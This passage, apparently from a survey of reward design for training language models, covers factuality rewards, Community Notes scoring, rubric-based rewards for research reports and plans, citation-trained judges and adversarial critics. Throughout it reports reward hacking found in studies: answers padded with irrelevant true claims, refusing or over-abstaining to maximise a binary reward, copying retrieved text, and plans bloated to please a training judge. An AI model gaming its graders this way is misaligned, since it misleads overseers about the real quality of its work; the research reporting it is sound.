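| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the new answer over the original model's. The model in the third row looks best on precision and detail but has the lowest win rate. The researchers found that it had padded its answers with true, general statements that had little to do with the question.

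The main model uses only precision and relevance, with λ set to 0, but gives 23% more supported claims than the original. The 1 in the denominator of F/(T+1) may help, because it lowers the scores of very short answers even without a separate term for detail. One correct claim scores 0.5, ten score 0.91 and fifty score 0.98.

For the final tests, the team used VeriScore's original models and a stronger judge than in training, which makes it less likely that the policy had merely learned the quirks of one grader. But the procedure was the same and no people checked the answers, so some over-optimisation could have gone unnoticed.

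### Checklists from the model's own answers

Precision does not penalize omissions. To reward completeness as well, Li, Wang and colleagues (*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) used the model's own knowledge to make a partial checklist of relevant facts for each question. They sampled eight answers from the untrained model, split them into claims, and checked each claim against Wikipedia. They kept the supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant items.

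During training, a language model marks each item on the checklist as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it, or missing from it. Recall is the share of all items that are consistent with the answer. Precision is the same share, counting only the items that the answer addresses. The checklist doesn't cover false statements on other matters, so the researchers also trained a small model on the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a claim is true.

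Neither the checklist nor the truth estimates worked well alone. On LongWiki, a test of long answers, the untrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.44. Training with the checklist alone barely changed either figure. Training with the truth estimates alone raised precision to 0.72 but cut recall to 0.37, because the model became too cautious. Training with both, with half the weight on the truth estimates and a quarter each on checklist recall and precision, gave a recall of 0.68 and a precision of 0.55.

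These checklists resemble the question-specific rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, but they need no expert reference answer. They also make grading faster because all searching happens beforehand. Scoring an answer took about 2 seconds, compared with 11 with VeriScore. But a checklist can't include a fact that appears in none of the model's eight samples. The method helps a model express what it already knows but doesn't teach it new facts, which Li, Wang and colleagues describe as a deliberate choice.

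### Rejecting any answer with an error

Claim counting, like a weighted sum of criteria, gives partial credit to an answer with a serious error. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) removed partial credit by using a binary retrieval-augmented reward. Before training, they stored up to ten relevant web pages for each prompt. For each rollout, a program selects the eight most relevant passages from those pages, and a language model checks the whole answer against them. The reward is 0 if the model finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. This is two to four times as fast as checking every claim, though there is even less to check when a critic names a single doubtful fact.

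Suppose a biography of a scientist makes ten claims. Nine are true, and the tenth gives the wrong year of birth. Claim counting gives the biography 0.9, or 9/11 (about 0.82) with the extra 1 in Meta's denominator. The binary reward is 0 if a retrieved passage gives the right year, but 1 if no passage mentions the year, because the checker then finds no contradiction.

The table puts this biography in a group with three other answers:

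| Answer | Share of true claims | GRPO advantage | Binary reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten claims, nine true | 0.9 | +0.71 | 0 | −1 |
| Ten claims, six true | 0.6 | −0.06 | 0 | −1 |
| Three claims, all true | 1.0 | +0.96 | 1 | +1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −1.60 | 1 | +1 |

(An answer with no claims has no defined precision. The table counts it as 0, as Meta's formula does.)

Claim counting makes the biography more probable, including the wrong year, while the binary reward makes it less probable. But the binary reward doesn't distinguish between one error and four, and it scores "I don't know" the same as three true facts. If it were the only reward, a policy could maximise it by refusing every question. The binary reward also disadvantages long answers. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true, an answer with ten claims is free of errors 35% of the time,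 and one with fifty claims only 0.5% of the time.

The training objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy π from the original model π_ref, multiplied by a constant β. In theory, the best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is its reward. That factor is the same for every answer with a reward of 1, so the ratios between these answers' probabilities don't change. If the original model was more likely to give a particular correct answer than to refuse, the best policy is too.

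Real training only approximates this ideal, and the results depend on β. In one comparison, a β of 0.001 led to short, uninformative answers, while 0.003 prevented this. The main experiments used 0.001 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0.003 for the 4-billion one, so β probably needs tuning for each model.

For the larger model, the share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. In biographies, the model mostly dropped false claims. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

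The model learned to abstain on short questions. On PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, it declined to answer 55.2% of the questions. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions, and correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%, so the model declined a few questions that it could have answered correctly. It had not lost factual knowledge, since its accuracy when made to guess was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training.

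Its average score on ten tests of general skills, including mathematics, coding and following instructions, was 62.2, against 61.6 for the original. The average held steady partly because the researchers stopped training if the score on any test fell by more than 10%. A model trained on VeriScore did nearly as well on long answers, where 40.6% of its claims were false, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, dropped from 54.7 to 42.2. The binary reward left that score almost unchanged, at 53.9. The comparison apparently used VeriScore without the relevance term that Meta had added to prevent such a drop.

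Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute their result to judging the answer as a whole and giving no partial credit. Making the reward binary was not enough, since a version that gave 1 whenever VeriScore exceeded 0.5 still made answers less helpful. So did a 0-to-10 rating of the whole answer's accuracy.

### Ratings from people who usually disagree

Many disputed posts are misleading because of what they leave out, and a search for contradictions may not catch that. In Community Notes, users write short notes that add context to such posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if its score is high enough. The score is not an average. It comes from matrix factorisation, a method that explains a large table of ratings with a few numbers for each user and each note. The rating of note n by user u is modelled as

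$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

where μ is the general level of ratings and i_u is how generous the user is. The product f_u f_n captures how well the user's viewpoint fits the note's, and in practice f_u closely follows political leaning. What remains is i_n, the note's appeal across viewpoints, and this is its helpfulness score.

Suppose that 80 left-leaning users (f_u = −1) rate a note as helpful and 20 right-leaning users (f_u = +1) rate it as not helpful, and that μ + i_u is 0.5 for everyone. The average rating is 0.8, but f_n = −0.5 fully explains the ratings, so i_n is 0. A second note has an average rating of 0.75 from each side. Its ratings don't depend on viewpoint, so f_n is 0 and i_n is 0.25, which gives it a higher score than the first note despite its lower average rating.

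*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes "reinforcement learning from community feedback", which uses this score to train language models. A note needs about ten ratings to be shown, so people can't rate every rollout. Instead, a reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a note, and a program would calculate the expected i_n from these predictions.

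The proposal, co-written by members of the Community Notes team, also describes two risks. A model might learn to write notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are false, since helpfulness is not the same as accuracy. It might also settle on a single bland, inoffensive style. To counter the second risk, Li, De and colleagues suggest also rewarding originality.

AI systems have been able to submit notes since September 2025, and their results show that the score is hard to interpret. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI note writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. This advantage shrank towards both political extremes, more steeply on the right. But 13.1% of the AI notes reached helpful status, compared with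 18.0% of the human notes.

Li and Bakker attribute this mostly to timing. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so AI notes tended to arrive later. They received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and the algorithm pulls i_n towards 0 when a note has few ratings. Among raters who had judged every note on a post, AI notes scored higher than human notes (0.21 versus 0.18). A reward based on the raw score would partly measure how early a note appeared.

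*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, June 2026) examined 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts. X's model Grok drafts these notes and then revises them in response to users' ratings and suggestions. Final versions scored higher than first drafts, and revisions that took up an objection to the main claim were associated with larger gains. However, only 1.8% of these collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI-written notes and 9.0% of human-written ones.

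A lack of raters was again part of the reason, because collaborative notes had a median of 5 raters, against 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human ones. The rise in scores between versions is also uncertain evidence of better writing, because only 41% of those who rated a first version also rated the second. Grok used the feedback to revise the note without any update to its parameters, so the study does not test the training proposal.

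The closest known attempt at such training is CN Grok, a version of Grok made for writing notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) write in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that it received specialised post-training based on Community Notes data. That could equally mean reinforcement learning on ratings or imitating notes that people had rated as helpful. It is not established whether anyone has used the helpfulness score as a reward.

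The ratings do help to choose between finished notes. CN Grok is part of a system, the Community Writer, which drafts up to three notes with each of its two Grok models. A small classifier, trained to predict users' ratings and the tags they attach, then picks the best draft from each model. In June 2026 the system wrote 52% of all notes that reached helpful status, while using 22% of the ratings. These figures are for the whole system, which also decides which posts to write about and deletes notes that are doing badly, so they don't show how much the training of CN Grok contributed. Other developers can't easily run the experiment because X prohibits using its content to train foundation models.

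## Rewards for research reports and research plans

A model that writes a rubric for a research report from the question alone often lacks the information to specify what a complete report would contain. Some researchers therefore search for evidence before writing the rubric, or collect the evidence first and build the question around it. Others extract criteria from published papers, and one group trained on citation counts instead of rubrics.

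### Rubrics that change during training

DR Tulu is an open model with 8 billion parameters that researches a question on the web and in scientific papers and then writes a report with citations. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained it with what they call evolving rubrics. For each question, the method works as follows:

1. Before training, a program runs a search on the question, and a language model writes an initial rubric from the top ten results. These criteria stay in use throughout training.
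2. Each time the question comes up, the policy produces eight reports, each based on its own searches.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the eight reports, the search results behind them and the existing criteria. It can then add up to five criteria that separate the better reports from the worse ones. Positive criteria describe strengths, such as a relevant finding that only some of the reports include, and negative criteria describe faults.
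4. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, marks each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion, and the weighted marks give the rubric reward.
5. The program drops any added criterion on which all eight reports got the same mark. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their marks and keeps the top five for the next time the question comes up.

The policy also gets separate rewards for correct formatting, for making up to three searches, and for citations that support the claims they are attached to.

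Dropping a criterion on which all the reports score alike doesn't change the update at that step, because adding the same amount to every reward has no effect in GRPO. But when the remaining criteria are ranked by spread, one that only the best report meets can be dropped in favor of five less important ones that split the group evenly. If a share p of the reports meets a yes-or-no criterion, the standard deviation of the marks is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when four of the eight reports meet it and 0.33 when only one does.

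The method relies on privileged information that the rubric writer has and the policy lacks. While writing a report, the policy has only the results of its own searches. The rubric writer has the results from all eight rollouts and can compare the finished reports. Suppose only one of the eight rollouts on the earlier migraine question finds the largest randomised trial. The rubric writer can then add a criterion that the report must give the trial's null result. Finding the trial was hard, but the judge only has to check whether the report gives that result. But if the initial search and all eight rollouts miss the trial, the rubric will probably miss it too.

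Comparing reports also reveals faults that nobody predicted. Some rollouts copied retrieved text word for word, which raises the citation score without any synthesis. A negative criterion can penalise this. In a small demonstration, Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering. The only initial criterion was that the survey mention the first paper on the technique. Some responses contained Python code, a known tendency of Qwen models. With evolving rubrics, the rubric gained a criterion against irrelevant code, and the code became rarer than in a run that kept only the initial criterion.

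Searching first also makes the criteria more specific. Shao and colleagues used a model with web access to classify the criteria. It classified 22% of the "closed-book" criteria, which were written without a search, as stating a fact that the report should contain, compared with 56% of the initial search-based criteria and 52% of the evolving ones. Most of the closed-book criteria only named a topic to discuss, so a report could meet them with a passing mention or an invented fact.

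### What evolving rubrics added

DR Tulu started from Qwen3-8B and first learned to imitate about 16,000 examples of research, most of them by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions followed, and took 4,000 steps, 70 days and 27,000 GPU-hours. Language models graded the results on four benchmarks, using rubrics that people had written or checked:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B with search | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
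|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA (scientific literature) | 57.2 | 72.3 | 88.3 |
| HealthBench | 5.9 | 38.1 | 52.8 |
| ResearchQA (academic questions) | 46.3 | 68.5 | 75.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench (general topics) | 18.2 | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| **Average** | 31.9 | 53.9 | 65.6 |

DR Tulu's final average was slightly above the 64.9 of OpenAI's Deep Research, a commercial product from 2025. On ScholarQA, Deep Research cost about $1.80 per question, while DR Tulu cost about $0.002.

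Part of the large gain on ScholarQA came from better citations, since that benchmark also scores whether the cited sources support the claims. But the citation reward doesn't seem to have been the main cause of DR Tulu's improvement. The researchers continued one run from step 650 with and without that reward, and the averages at step 1,300 were 60.6 with it and 61.2 without it.

Shao and colleagues compared three kinds of rubric by training an earlier version of the model for 500 steps with each, keeping the criteria fixed. The model's average score across four benchmarks started at 54.7 and reached 54.8 with a generic rubric for all questions, 55.6 with closed-book rubrics and 56.7 with search-based ones. These differences are small, and the gain from search-based rubrics came almost entirely from ScholarQA, where the score rose by 9.4 points. Scores on the other three benchmarks changed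 by between −1.7 and +0.4. The experiment used only scientific questions, which resemble those in ScholarQA.

Over 2,500 training steps, evolving rubrics raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points more than fixed search-based rubrics did, and the gap widened as training went on. Most of the improvement over that period would therefore have happened with fixed rubrics. Both kinds of rubric did better than random rewards, which matters because earlier work had found that some Qwen models improve at mathematics even with random rewards.

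The gains did not depend on a strong judge either. After 1,000 steps, the average was 59.6 when the GPT models wrote and applied the criteria, and 58.3 when Qwen3-8B, the model that DR Tulu started from, did both. Some of that 1.3-point loss may have come from Qwen3-8B writing the rubrics from the final reports alone, because the search results did not fit into its input.

Developers cannot pick the best of several training methods by comparing their training rewards. A run that skipped the imitation stage earned more reward than the standard one but scored far lower on the benchmarks, although reward and benchmark scores usually rose together within a single run. Shao and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned the training judge's preferences, and that the benchmarks' rubrics cover qualities that the training rubrics leave out. They also suspect that when every report in a group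 is poor, the judge chooses between them on superficial features.

The team also tested DR Tulu on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, for which medical experts had recorded the key facts. It was competitive with larger commercial systems at supporting its claims and relating its sources to each other. But GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both with search, included more of the experts' facts.

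### Evidence first, question second

A short question rarely specifies everything a good report should cover. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids guessing by collecting the evidence first and deriving both the question and the rubric from it.

Their program picks a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers, turns it into a broad question and retrieves documents. A language model then splits the question into narrower ones and retrieves documents for each. It repeats this up to three levels down, with at most six branches at the top and fewer below. The resulting "evidence tree" has 54 questions on average, of which 39 are leaves.

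The model then works up from the leaves, merging about five related ones into each research question and writing an average of seven criteria for it. About 58% of the criteria are factual and come with supporting documents, which the judge receives during training. The rest concern reasoning, such as comparing two explanations. GPT-5.1 then checks each question and rubric against the tree. It revised 91.5% of them and discarded 7.9%, leaving 9,064 question-rubric pairs.

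Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on these rubrics, which stayed fixed. After 140 steps and about 750 GPU-hours, the model averaged 68.3 on three of DR Tulu's benchmarks (all but HealthBench). They compare this with a version of DR Tulu that averaged 68.2 after 1,900 steps and 9,700 GPU-hours, about 13 times as many. DR Tulu's final model, trained for 4,000 steps, averages 69.8, 1.5 points more than DeepRubric's model, but took 36 times as many GPU-hours. Doubling DeepRubric's data and training steps raised its average to 69.4.

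Better rubrics may not explain all of the saving. DeepRubric's policy searched a local copy of its documents during training, which is faster and more stable than searching the live web. Rate limits on search services slowed DR Tulu's training, which also ran out of search credits several times. Counting rollouts avoids most of this problem, and DeepRubric used about a seventh as many as the 1,900-step version of DR Tulu.

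A better test of the rubrics keeps the questions and the training method the same. After 75 steps, the averages were:

| Rubric | Average |
|---|---|
| Evidence tree, revised by GPT-5.1 | 67.1 |
| Evidence tree, revised by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.0 |
| Evidence tree, not revised | 65.6 |
| Closed-book | 64.8 |
| Search-based | 63.3 |

The tree helped even without GPT-5.1's revisions, but it had an advantage because the questions came from the same trees. Surprisingly, search-based rubrics did worse than closed-book ones, the reverse of what Shao and colleagues found. One possible reason is that DeepRubric's questions combine several subtopics. A single search may return passages about only one or two of them, and a rubric based on those passages would neglect the others. But search-based rubrics did only 1.5 points worse here and 1.1 points better for DR Tulu, so it is unclear whether searching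 once before writing a rubric helps.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the rubrics directly by changing three to five facts, such as names or dates, in each of 750 reports. The judge scored the original above the altered version 93.9% of the time with evidence-tree rubrics and 86.8% of the time with search-based rubrics. The reports came from the model trained on evidence-tree rubrics, so they may have been especially likely to contain the facts those rubrics check.

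### Research plans

A research plan is harder to grade than a report because it concerns work that nobody has done yet. The best test would be to carry out the plan, but this is slow and, in medicine, could be dangerous. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) instead uses published papers as evidence of what a good plan requires.

For each paper, a language model describes up to three of the paper's new ideas and the research goal its authors had before they came up with each one. The model also writes 15 criteria and a reference plan based on the paper. Claude Sonnet 4 then cuts the criteria to ten and selects the best goal. This produced 6,872 training goals from machine-learning papers, 6,573 from preprints in eight other subjects (including physics and economics), and a set from medical papers.

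One goal is to design a system that automatically improves the instructions language models receive for using software tools. About half of the criteria for this goal repeat requirements stated in it, for example that the system be fully automated. The policy can't see the others. One of them is that the system should learn by trial and error, which sounds more like the original paper's method than a requirement for any good solution. A plan that solved the problem another way could lose marks.

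The policy is a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and the judge is a frozen copy of it from before training. The judge has the criteria and the reference plan as privileged information. Goel and colleagues found that models of this size were too lenient, so they instruct the judge to list the plan's weaknesses first. For each criterion, it then checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines:

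- It covers everything in the criterion.
- It is specific about how to do the work.
- It has no overlooked flaws.
- It justifies its choices.
- It doesn't waste money or effort.
- It raises no ethical problems.
- It is consistent with the rest of the plan.

A criterion counts as met only if the judge finds no violation. The reward is the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan is longer than 750 words or has the wrong format. A plan of 740 words that meets six of ten criteria earns 0.6, but with 20 more words it would earn −0.4. In early experiments without a limit, plans grew much longer, because a longer plan has more chances to meet a criterion and language models tend to favour long answers.

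Both parts of the grading helped in tests with a smaller policy of 4 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the policy's plans met 12.0% of the criteria before training and 29.7% after training with both parts. Training with only the general guidelines raised this to 20.9%, and training with only the goal-specific criteria raised it to 19.8%. Training the policy to imitate the reference plans lowered it to 3.4%. The reference plans met only 24.1% of the criteria, although they came from the same papers as the criteria. Goel and colleagues attribute this to important details missing from the model-written summaries of the papers.

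### What the experts preferred

In the main evaluation, 25 machine-learning researchers compared plans from the 30-billion-parameter model before and after training. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 goals, spending 45 minutes per comparison and 225 hours in total. Because they judged the plans as a whole, their judgments are stronger evidence than a benchmark score.

| Question | Trained model preferred |
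|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meets the requirements | 77.1% |
| More thorough and robust | 72.5% |
| Likely to produce better results | 73.4% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, less needless complexity | 36.4% |

When all three experts agreed on which plan was better overall, they chose the trained model's plan 31 times and the original model's twice. The trained model's plans had an average rating of 7.9 out of 10, up from 7.3 for the original model's. The experts also rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. These ratings support the individual criteria but don't show whether a rubric left out something important.

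The reward could explain the losses on clarity and feasibility. Adding a control experiment or another dataset can help a plan meet a criterion, and only one of the seven guidelines penalizes needless work. The judge also applied that guideline badly. During training, the efficiency scores it gave rose, while those given by Claude Sonnet 4, which was not used in the reward, fell.

The two judges' overall scores diverged later, after about step 120. Until then, the plans met more and more criteria according to both judges. Afterwards, the training judge's scores kept rising, but Claude's did not keep up. Goel and colleagues read some of the later plans and found superfluous details that may have inflated the training judge's scores. The expert study used the model from step 100, before this divergence in overall scores, but the experts already considered its plans less feasible.

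However, Claude was not a reliable stand-in for the experts. Its overall preference matched the expert majority's in only 50.0% of cases, and Cohen's kappa was 0.08, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The divergence after step 120 therefore shows that the training judge's scores stopped carrying over to another judge, but it does not show exactly when the plans stopped improving for human readers.

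A jury of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, deciding by majority, did better. It agreed with the experts on 69.2% of the comparisons (kappa 0.297), while chance agreement would have been about 56%, given how often the jury and the experts each preferred the trained model. GPT-5 alone reached 75.3% (kappa 0.44). Adding weaker judges therefore seems to have reduced agreement with the experts, though the difference is uncertain with only about 100 comparisons.

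The judges were also much stricter than the experts on individual criteria. When the experts considered a criterion met, the judges agreed only 22–49% of the time, possibly because the experts gave credit for imperfect attempts. If a judge is equally strict with every plan, the ranking doesn't change, but a low score doesn't mean that a plan is useless.

### Transfer between fields

Outside machine learning, Goel and colleagues relied on the jury. In relative terms, a model trained only on medical goals met 15% more criteria than the original model in machine learning and 17.5% more on the preprints. In economics, training on medical goals raised the share of criteria met from 26.0% to 32.4%, while training on the preprints themselves raised it to 29.9%. In mathematics, the model trained on medical goals improved only from 14.3% to 17.7%.

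These results suggest that the model learned something general about planning, such as being specific and justifying its choices. But training and testing used the same seven guidelines in every field, so part of the transfer may come from learning to satisfy those guidelines.

Direct comparisons gave a less consistent picture. When judges chose between whole plans from the original model and from a model trained in the same field as the goals, they preferred the trained model's plans this often:

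| Judge | Machine learning | Preprints | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.2% | 55.9% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 64.8% | 69.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.8% | 29.3% | 28.5% |

Claude had low agreement with the machine learning experts, which is a reason to give its verdicts less weight. But nobody has measured how well any of these judges agrees with experts in the other fields, so it is unclear whether medical researchers would prefer the trained model's plans.

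### Citations instead of rubrics

Citation counts take little effort to collect as labels, because other researchers have already produced them. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026) uses these counts to train one model to judge research ideas and another to propose them. Its method shares the name "reinforcement learning from community feedback" with the proposal for Community Notes, but uses citations as feedback instead of ratings.

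The data for this stage are 720,341 pairs of papers drawn from 2.1 million preprints. The papers in each pair come from the same field and about the same time, but one has far more citations. The judge reads both titles and abstracts, reasons about them and predicts which paper has more citations. The citation counts provide the answer key, so the reward is verifiable.

Each test pair appeared twice, with the order of the papers reversed, and the judge had to be right both times. Random guessing would therefore succeed only 25% of the time. The accuracy of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4. It also improved on several related tests:

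| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers from 2025, after the training period | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention to papers | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The peer-review result suggests that the judge learned more than which papers attract citations. Reviewers usually score a paper before it has many citations, and they read the whole text. Author fame doesn't seem to be the main explanation either, because the judge also improved on pairs of papers linked to the same professor. When the judge was trained only on computer science papers, its accuracy across all fields still rose to 76.4%, with gains in mathematics and physics.

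Tong and colleagues then used a smaller, 4-billion-parameter version of the judge to train the model that proposes ideas. This model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes several follow-up ideas, each with a title and abstract. As in the fiction experiment by Motwani and colleagues, an idea's reward is the share of the other ideas that it beats.

Three other language models decided by majority vote which ideas had more potential impact. They preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter policy's ideas to the original model's in 81.5% of cases. But a policy trained with the same judge before that judge had learned from citations already won 73.0% of cases, so most of the improvement came from training on a language model's preferences. Learning from citations added 8.5 points, and 12.5 points on papers published after the training period.

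The policy's average win rate against ideas from GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 30.3% to 54.2%, but those models were also the judges. No researcher rated the ideas and nobody carried them out, so the evidence that the policy's ideas improved is much weaker than the evidence that its predictions did.

Citation counts measure how often later authors refer to a paper, not whether it is correct. Matching papers by field and date removes some of the largest distortions, but researchers also cite work to criticise it, and a widely used dataset or piece of software can collect more citations than a deeper result that few people build on. Tong and colleagues note that some important papers receive few citations at first. Counts for papers from 2025 cover only a short period, so they partly reflect what was fashionable at the time.

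A judge trained on published papers can also reward ideas that wouldn't work. Published abstracts usually describe finished work, but the policy can write an attractive abstract for a project that would fail, and the judge doesn't see a method section or results that would expose the problem. Tong and colleagues say future work should assess feasibility, and suggest carrying out some of the ideas. Until someone does, a higher reward shows only that an idea resembles the abstracts of highly cited papers, not that it would lead to good research.

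## Critics that search for a flaw

An answer can fail in more ways than a rubric can list. A research report might misdate a study, leave out a condition that limits the study's result, or cite a source that doesn't support the claim. A rubric writer who hasn't seen the report can only guess which of these errors it will contain. But one real flaw is enough to mark the report down, so a critic that finds one could replace a long list of checks with a single check.

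*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, builds a training method on this idea. The policy and the critic learn by competing with each other.

### From every criterion to the worst one

Let C(s) be the set of all criteria that a correct answer to prompt s must meet, including those that nobody has written down. R(s, a, c) is 1 if answer a meets criterion c and 0 if it doesn't. An answer is correct only if it meets every criterion, so the ideal policy π maximises

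$$\mathbb{E}_{s,\; a \sim \pi}\left[\prod_{c \in C(s)} R(s, a, c)\right]$$

The product is 1 if every factor is 1, and 0 as soon as any factor is 0. The same is true of the smallest factor, so

$$\prod_{c \in C(s)} R(s, a, c) = \min_{c \in C(s)} R(s, a, c)$$

The task is now to find one criterion that the answer fails, but going through an endless list to find it is still impossible. RLAC gives the search to a critic κ, which reads the prompt and the answer and proposes one criterion. For a given answer, the expected value of R under the critic is a weighted average of zeros and ones. It can't be lower than the minimum, and it equals the minimum if the critic always proposes a failed criterion when there is one. The objective becomes

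$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\kappa} \; \mathbb{E}_{s,\; a \sim \pi,\; c \sim \kappa}\left[R(s, a, c)\right]$$

This matches the original objective only if the critic always finds a flaw when there is one. If it finds a flaw with probability q, a flawed answer gets an average reward of 1 − q instead of 0. The biography in the earlier example has nine true claims and a wrong year of birth. A critic that picked claims at random would pick the wrong year one time in ten, so the average reward would be 0.9, the same as from claim counting. A perfect critic would give the biography 0, as would the binary reward that rejects any answer with an error, and a partly trained critic would give an average reward between 0 and 0.9.

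### One round with a biography

In the main experiment, the policy writes short biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages. A round goes as follows:

1. The policy writes ten biographies of the same person, each eight sentences long.
2. The critic makes four proposals for each biography. A proposal gives a reason, the number of a sentence, and a suspect claim from it in at most eight words. In the example in the critic's prompt, the claim is that Albert Einstein was born in New York City.
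3. The validator checks that the claim really appears in that sentence. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia, using part of FactScore, an established measure of the share of facts in a text that are correct.
4. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the biography 0. If it is true, the biography earns 1 and the critic 0.
5. The training program updates both models with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of outputs and makes the better one more probable and the worse one less. For the policy, it pairs biographies that passed with biographies that failed. For the critic, it pairs successful proposals with unsuccessful ones.

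Without the first check in step 3, the critic could win by attributing a false statement to a biography that never made it.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on 50 people who were not in the training set. The facts are averages per biography:

| Training reward | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
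| General-purpose reward model | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC needed less than a fifth as many validator calls as checking every fact. With 120 people in the training set, ten biographies per person and four proposals per biography, it makes 4,800 calls per round. Each biography contains roughly 30 facts, so checking them all would take about 36,000 calls. The reduction was smaller for four-sentence biographies, which have fewer facts to check. These counts exclude the compute needed to run and train the critic, a model as large as the policy.

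RLAC's gain in accuracy is much less impressive than its reduction in checking. Checking every fact produced slightly more correct facts than RLAC, but also more incorrect ones. FactScore was both the validator and the final test. Neither method rewarded the policy for choosing the most important facts about a person.

### Why the critic has to keep learning

Wu and colleagues also trained a policy against a static critic, which stayed as it was while the policy improved. In another run they kept the adversarial critic but replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones. The figures match their experiments with the smaller Qwen3-4B:

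| Set-up | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Adversarial critic | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |
| Static critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |

The static critic's policy has slightly higher precision, but it gives fewer correct facts than the original model did. The adversarial critic's policy gives 3.8 more correct facts per biography than the static critic's, and 1.1 more incorrect ones. Both policies had to write eight sentences, so the static critic's policy put less information into each. Most readers would probably prefer the fuller biography. For medical advice, where one more error could do harm, the choice is less obvious.

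During training, the static critic was soon doing little better than picking facts at random. According to the validator, about 81% of the facts this critic called false were true, close to the 82.5% of facts that were correct in the policy's test biographies. For the adversarial critic, about 60% of the facts it called false were true by the sixteenth round, compared with 81.7% of the facts in its policy's test biographies. It was therefore still finding errors about twice as often as random picking would. These comparisons are rough because they set training figures against test figures.

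The same thing happened in programming, where the critic proposes a test case meant to break the policy's code. Over three rounds, the share of test cases that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% for the static critic but stayed above 39% for the adversarial critic.

When the validator's verdicts were random, the policy ended up slightly worse than it started. The flaws the critic reports are evidently of little use for training unless a reliable validator confirms them, though the experiment doesn't show how reliable it has to be.

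### When nothing can confirm the flaw

A claim about where Einstein was born can be checked against Wikipedia, but no reference work can settle whether an argument begs the question or whether a synthesis gives too much weight to a small trial. If another language model judges whether such a flaw is real, the critic is rewarded for any flaw that model accepts, so an invented flaw that sounds right earns as much reward as a real one.

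Trivial flaws are a problem even when they are real, because the min-max objective treats all criteria alike. A slightly wrong date counts as much as a false conclusion. Almost any long argument has some minor weakness, so a critic that always found one would give every rollout a reward of 0, leaving the policy with nothing to learn from.

OpenAI encountered invented and trivial flaws when it trained CriticGPT, a critic for code written by ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which they used to train the critic.

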